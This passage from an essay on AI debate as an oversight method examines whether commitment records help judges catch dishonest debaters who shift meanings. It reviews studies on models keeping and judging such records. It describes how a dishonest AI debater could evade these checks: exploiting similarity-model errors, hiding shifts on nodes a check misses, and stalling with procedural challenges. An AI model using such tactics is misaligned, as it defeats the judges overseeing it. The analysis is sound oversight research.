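- **The debaters decided when they had lost.** Each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or withdrawn its opening claim. A debater who never gave up could not lose.
- **The topic had no correct answer.** Neither ranking can show whether the better-placed debaters were more often right.
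- **The readers had no record and saw only four turns at a time.** Many shifts would have fallen outside the excerpt, and nobody asked the readers to look for them. The readers also agreed little with one another, scoring 0.188 on a scale like the one above.
- **The models are no longer current.** Newer ones might be more careful about their commitments, or better at arguing around them.

The debating models could consult both stores as they wrote, but every debate used stores, so the experiment also cannot show whether this access made the models more consistent.

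### When a model keeps the record

PERSUASIO is more informative about how a record can go wrong. To update a store, a language model first has to label each sentence as one of Prakken's six moves. Robinson and colleagues tested three models on this step with 60 sentences, and the models scored between 0.60 and 0.62 out of 1. Many of the errors came from confusing a demand for reasons with a neutral question, which doesn't affect a store because neither move changes it. But GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75 on the four moves that do change a store.

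In the next step, which matters more for shifts in meaning, a model discards new claims that seem too similar to old ones. Robinson and colleagues also describe this step as checking whether the store already entails the claim, which is a different test from similarity.

Suppose Alice's store contains "Your passport will be late with the ordinary service", and she now says "Your passport will be late with any service". The first sentence does not entail the second, so an entailment check would add the new claim. But the sentences are similar, so a similarity check might discard it. The store would then list only the weaker claim, and a judge who trusted it would miss the stronger one, which a judge who had read the transcript would have seen.

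An entailment check can hide a retreat to a weaker claim. If Alice starts with "any service" and retreats to "the ordinary service", the check discards the second claim because the first entails it. The store still correctly shows that she has not withdrawn the strong claim, but it does not show that she is now defending only the weak one. A judge needs to see both to catch a motte-and-bailey pattern.

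Robinson and colleagues do not report how often the similarity check made mistakes, so it is unknown how many shifts it hid by merging claims with different meanings. This is the most worrying gap in the evidence, because the check has to decide whether two claims mean the same thing, and a model that could do that reliably could also find many of the shifts without a commitment store.

Models also make mistakes when linking arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested how well models could rebuild an argument graph from a debate's text. The score penalises missing and invented links, and a perfect score is 1. On a dataset from the jury drama *Twelve Angry Men*, the models averaged 0.36 without a worked example and 0.59 with one. Their best score was 0.71 on an act with 11 arguments, but 0.54 and 0.56 on acts with 33 and 39. This suggests that models are most likely to get the record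 wrong in long debates, where judges need it most.

Debate designers can avoid much of this by having the debaters write their own nodes and links, as the 2019 rules do, so that nobody has to guess what supports what. However, the dishonest debater then chooses the wording of their own entries in the record.

A record of retractions can also mislead if the debater does not act on them. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that a language model may acknowledge a correction and still rely on the assumption it was supposed to drop. The problem was clearest in coding tasks, where early assumptions become part of the program's structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it acted on them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. In a debate, if Alice withdraws a node but keeps three conclusions that depend on it, her store will look as if she had corrected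 her mistake.

### Debating well and judging badly

A model that can follow the rules of a formal dialogue may still be poor at checking such a dialogue. De Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested both abilities in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, a dialogue system for educational debate that descends from Mackenzie's 1979 system, and it used them in 28 debates with people. In 10 more debates, people argued with ordinary ChatGPT, and in another 13, both sides were models using the rules.

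In early trials, the model sometimes challenged every statement its opponent made. The researchers had to limit its questions and add rules for conceding before the debates felt natural. This supports the worry that AI debaters would use procedural moves to stall, although this model had not been trained to win.

People rated the model with the rules 3.8 out of 5 for persuasive skill and ChatGPT 3.1. The two systems' instructions also differed in other ways, and the groups were small, so the rules may not explain the difference in ratings.

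Five professional annotators and four language models that had not taken part in the debates then assessed the transcripts. They answered questions about each argument, such as whether it gave reasons and whether those reasons were relevant. Corrected for chance, the annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.86 out of 1. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question.

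The question closest to detecting a shift was whether a debater's reasons were consistent with one another or with the debater's thesis. GPT-4o gave the same answer as the annotators 81% of the time, but its agreement after allowing for chance was only 0.6. Phi-3.5, a smaller model, scored 0.0 on this second measure. The two measures differ because some answers are much more common than others. If 80 arguments out of 100 were consistent, a judge who called all of them consistent would be right 80% of the time and miss every inconsistency. de Wynter and Yuan found that the models tended to settle on the most common answer.

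The models also named the side they had scored higher as the winner only 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the annotators. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models did not understand the debates. That may go too far, since a model could understand an argument and still apply a scoring scale differently from a person. It is fair to conclude that a model that debates well under formal rules may still judge poorly.

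The annotators agreed with each other far less about who had won (0.41). People may find it easier to answer a narrow question about one argument than to weigh a whole debate. A commitment record would let a judge ask more of these narrow questions, such as whether two entries use "displacement" in the same sense. But five annotators can agree and still all overlook the same equivocation.

### Whether commitments reward honesty

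A record might help even if judges rarely consult it, because debaters may be more careful when they know others can quote them. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, make a theoretical argument of this kind. They imagine two debaters describing a picture to a judge who can inspect only one pixel. One says that the picture shows a dog and that a brown patch in the middle is its ear. The other says that the patch is a collar on a white cat. The exchange continues until one debater contradicts their own answer or an earlier commitment, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check, such as the colour of a single pixel.

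Kovařík and Carey call commitments critical for the success of debate. They argue that commitments make debates quicker and "incentivize consistency". Consistency should usually favour the honest debater, who only has to describe the actual picture, while a liar has to make every invented detail fit the others.

They do not prove this. Their mathematical model has no commitments, because its debaters can only reveal true facts about the world, one at a time. They propose adding commitments in future work, perhaps by representing the world as a network of connected claims, each of which affects how likely others are to be true.

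The argument is also weaker when claims are ambiguous, because a debater can repeat the same words with a different meaning. Debaters face pressure to be consistent only once the meaning of those words is on record, either in a definition or in an answer from cross-examination. A debater can also stay consistent by saying very little, so a reward for consistency needs some penalty for refusing to be specific.

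Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that a program can stop debaters only from repeating the exact same words, and they leave it to the judge to notice when someone makes an old point in new words. They also suggest holding a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. A dispute about whether two entries in a store mean the same thing could easily turn into that kind of debate.

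### What a record could make easier

The most obvious benefit of recording commitments is that judges have less to remember. *MADRAG* (2026) offers some support for this from essay marking, where one model argued for an essay's merits, another criticised it, and a third marked it. When the debate went beyond a single exchange, the marks agreed much less with the reference marks. The suggested explanation is that longer debates contain more padding, more drift and more contradictions between distant passages. However, nobody measured the drift, and the extra length alone could have reduced the agreement. A record saves effort only if judges can read it in place of most of the transcript, because having to read both would give them more to read than before.

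Seeing different wordings side by side would probably help more. In the iceberg debate, the judge could read "more of the ice is now under the water" next to "the extra displacement makes the tub overflow", without remembering a phrase from three rounds earlier. But a chronological list might put them 40 lines apart. The record would need to group entries by term, which again requires someone to notice that the term matters.

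Visible retractions are the most promising feature, because a program can do part of the checking. If Alice withdraws a node and the record keeps it, marked as withdrawn, the program can list every link that still starts from that node without understanding what the node means. This would catch debaters who keep using a claim they have withdrawn, but it fails if they bring the claim back in different words.

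### How a record could mislead

A sentence taken out of a conversation can lose what made it important. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), which studies courtroom questioning, argues that a commitment's value depends on the question under discussion. When a lawyer is testing a witness's mental stability and asks "Are you taking any medication?", the answer "Yes, sir" may harm the witness's credibility, though it might be harmless in another context. Likewise, Alice's answer "six weeks" supports very different arguments depending on whether Bob asked about the ordinary service or the fastest one. A record should therefore keep the question with the answer.

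Tidying the wording is just as dangerous. If a debater writes "the ice displaces more water" in one place and "the iceberg displaces more water" in another, a record keeper who prefers consistent terms might enter both as "the iceberg's displacement increases". The shift would then be missing from the record, although an attentive reader could have found it in the transcript. Exact quotation avoids this but makes the list longer and harder to read.

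A record could also make judges overconfident. A list with no contradictions looks like evidence that someone has checked the argument, even when the list doesn't explain the ambiguous words. None of these studies measured this effect. Overconfidence would be most harmful in a short debate, where the judge has little time to go back to the transcript.

Recorded commitments may also hurt honest debaters. When Alice rewords her passport node to say "with the ordinary service", the record shows a change, while a dishonest debater who never clarifies anything leaves a cleaner record. If judges treat every change as a sign of evasion, debaters will learn not to clarify, which defeats the record's purpose. Judges would need to distinguish refinements and open corrections from drift.

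Finally, a check that works on today's debaters could stop working once debaters have trained against it. If the check uses a model to compare the meanings of two claims, debaters that win by exploiting the model's errors will learn to write pairs of claims that the model treats as equivalent but the judge does not.

Given these risks, a record that quotes debaters exactly and keeps withdrawn claims visible seems more likely to help judges than one in which a model paraphrases claims and merges those it classifies as similar. Nobody has compared the two, so this judgement is based on how records can fail.

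### How many warnings would be right

Even a fairly good check would raise many false alarms. Suppose an argument graph has 100 nodes, and the meaning of ten of them shifts between uses. A judge or a model compares the record's entries and notices 80% of the shifts, but also wrongly flags 15% of the other 90 nodes. It raises eight correct warnings and, on average, 13.5 false ones. The share of warnings that are correct is:

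8 / (8 + 13.5) ≈ 0.37

The next table shows how this share changes if one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 13.5 | 37% |
| The check finds every shift | 10 | 13.5 | 43% |
| It flags only 5% of the sound nodes | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Only two nodes have shifted | 1.6 | 14.7 | 10% |

Finding every shift would improve the share only slightly, while cutting false alarms to 5% would improve it greatly. A record of what debaters meant by a term could therefore be valuable mainly for helping judges clear honest debaters quickly. If the record shows only that their wording changed, it might instead lead judges to suspect honest debaters, who also reword their claims.

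False alarms also take time. A judge who spends 30 seconds on each of the 21 or 22 warnings needs about 11 minutes, longer than the 2019 team wanted the whole task to last.

Shifts are much rarer among the nodes without a warning. There are 78.5 of these nodes on average, and only two have shifted, so a judge who picked one at random would have about a 2.5% chance of picking a shifted node. However, a dishonest debater who can predict what the check will miss will build the argument on those two nodes, where the judge has the least reason to look.
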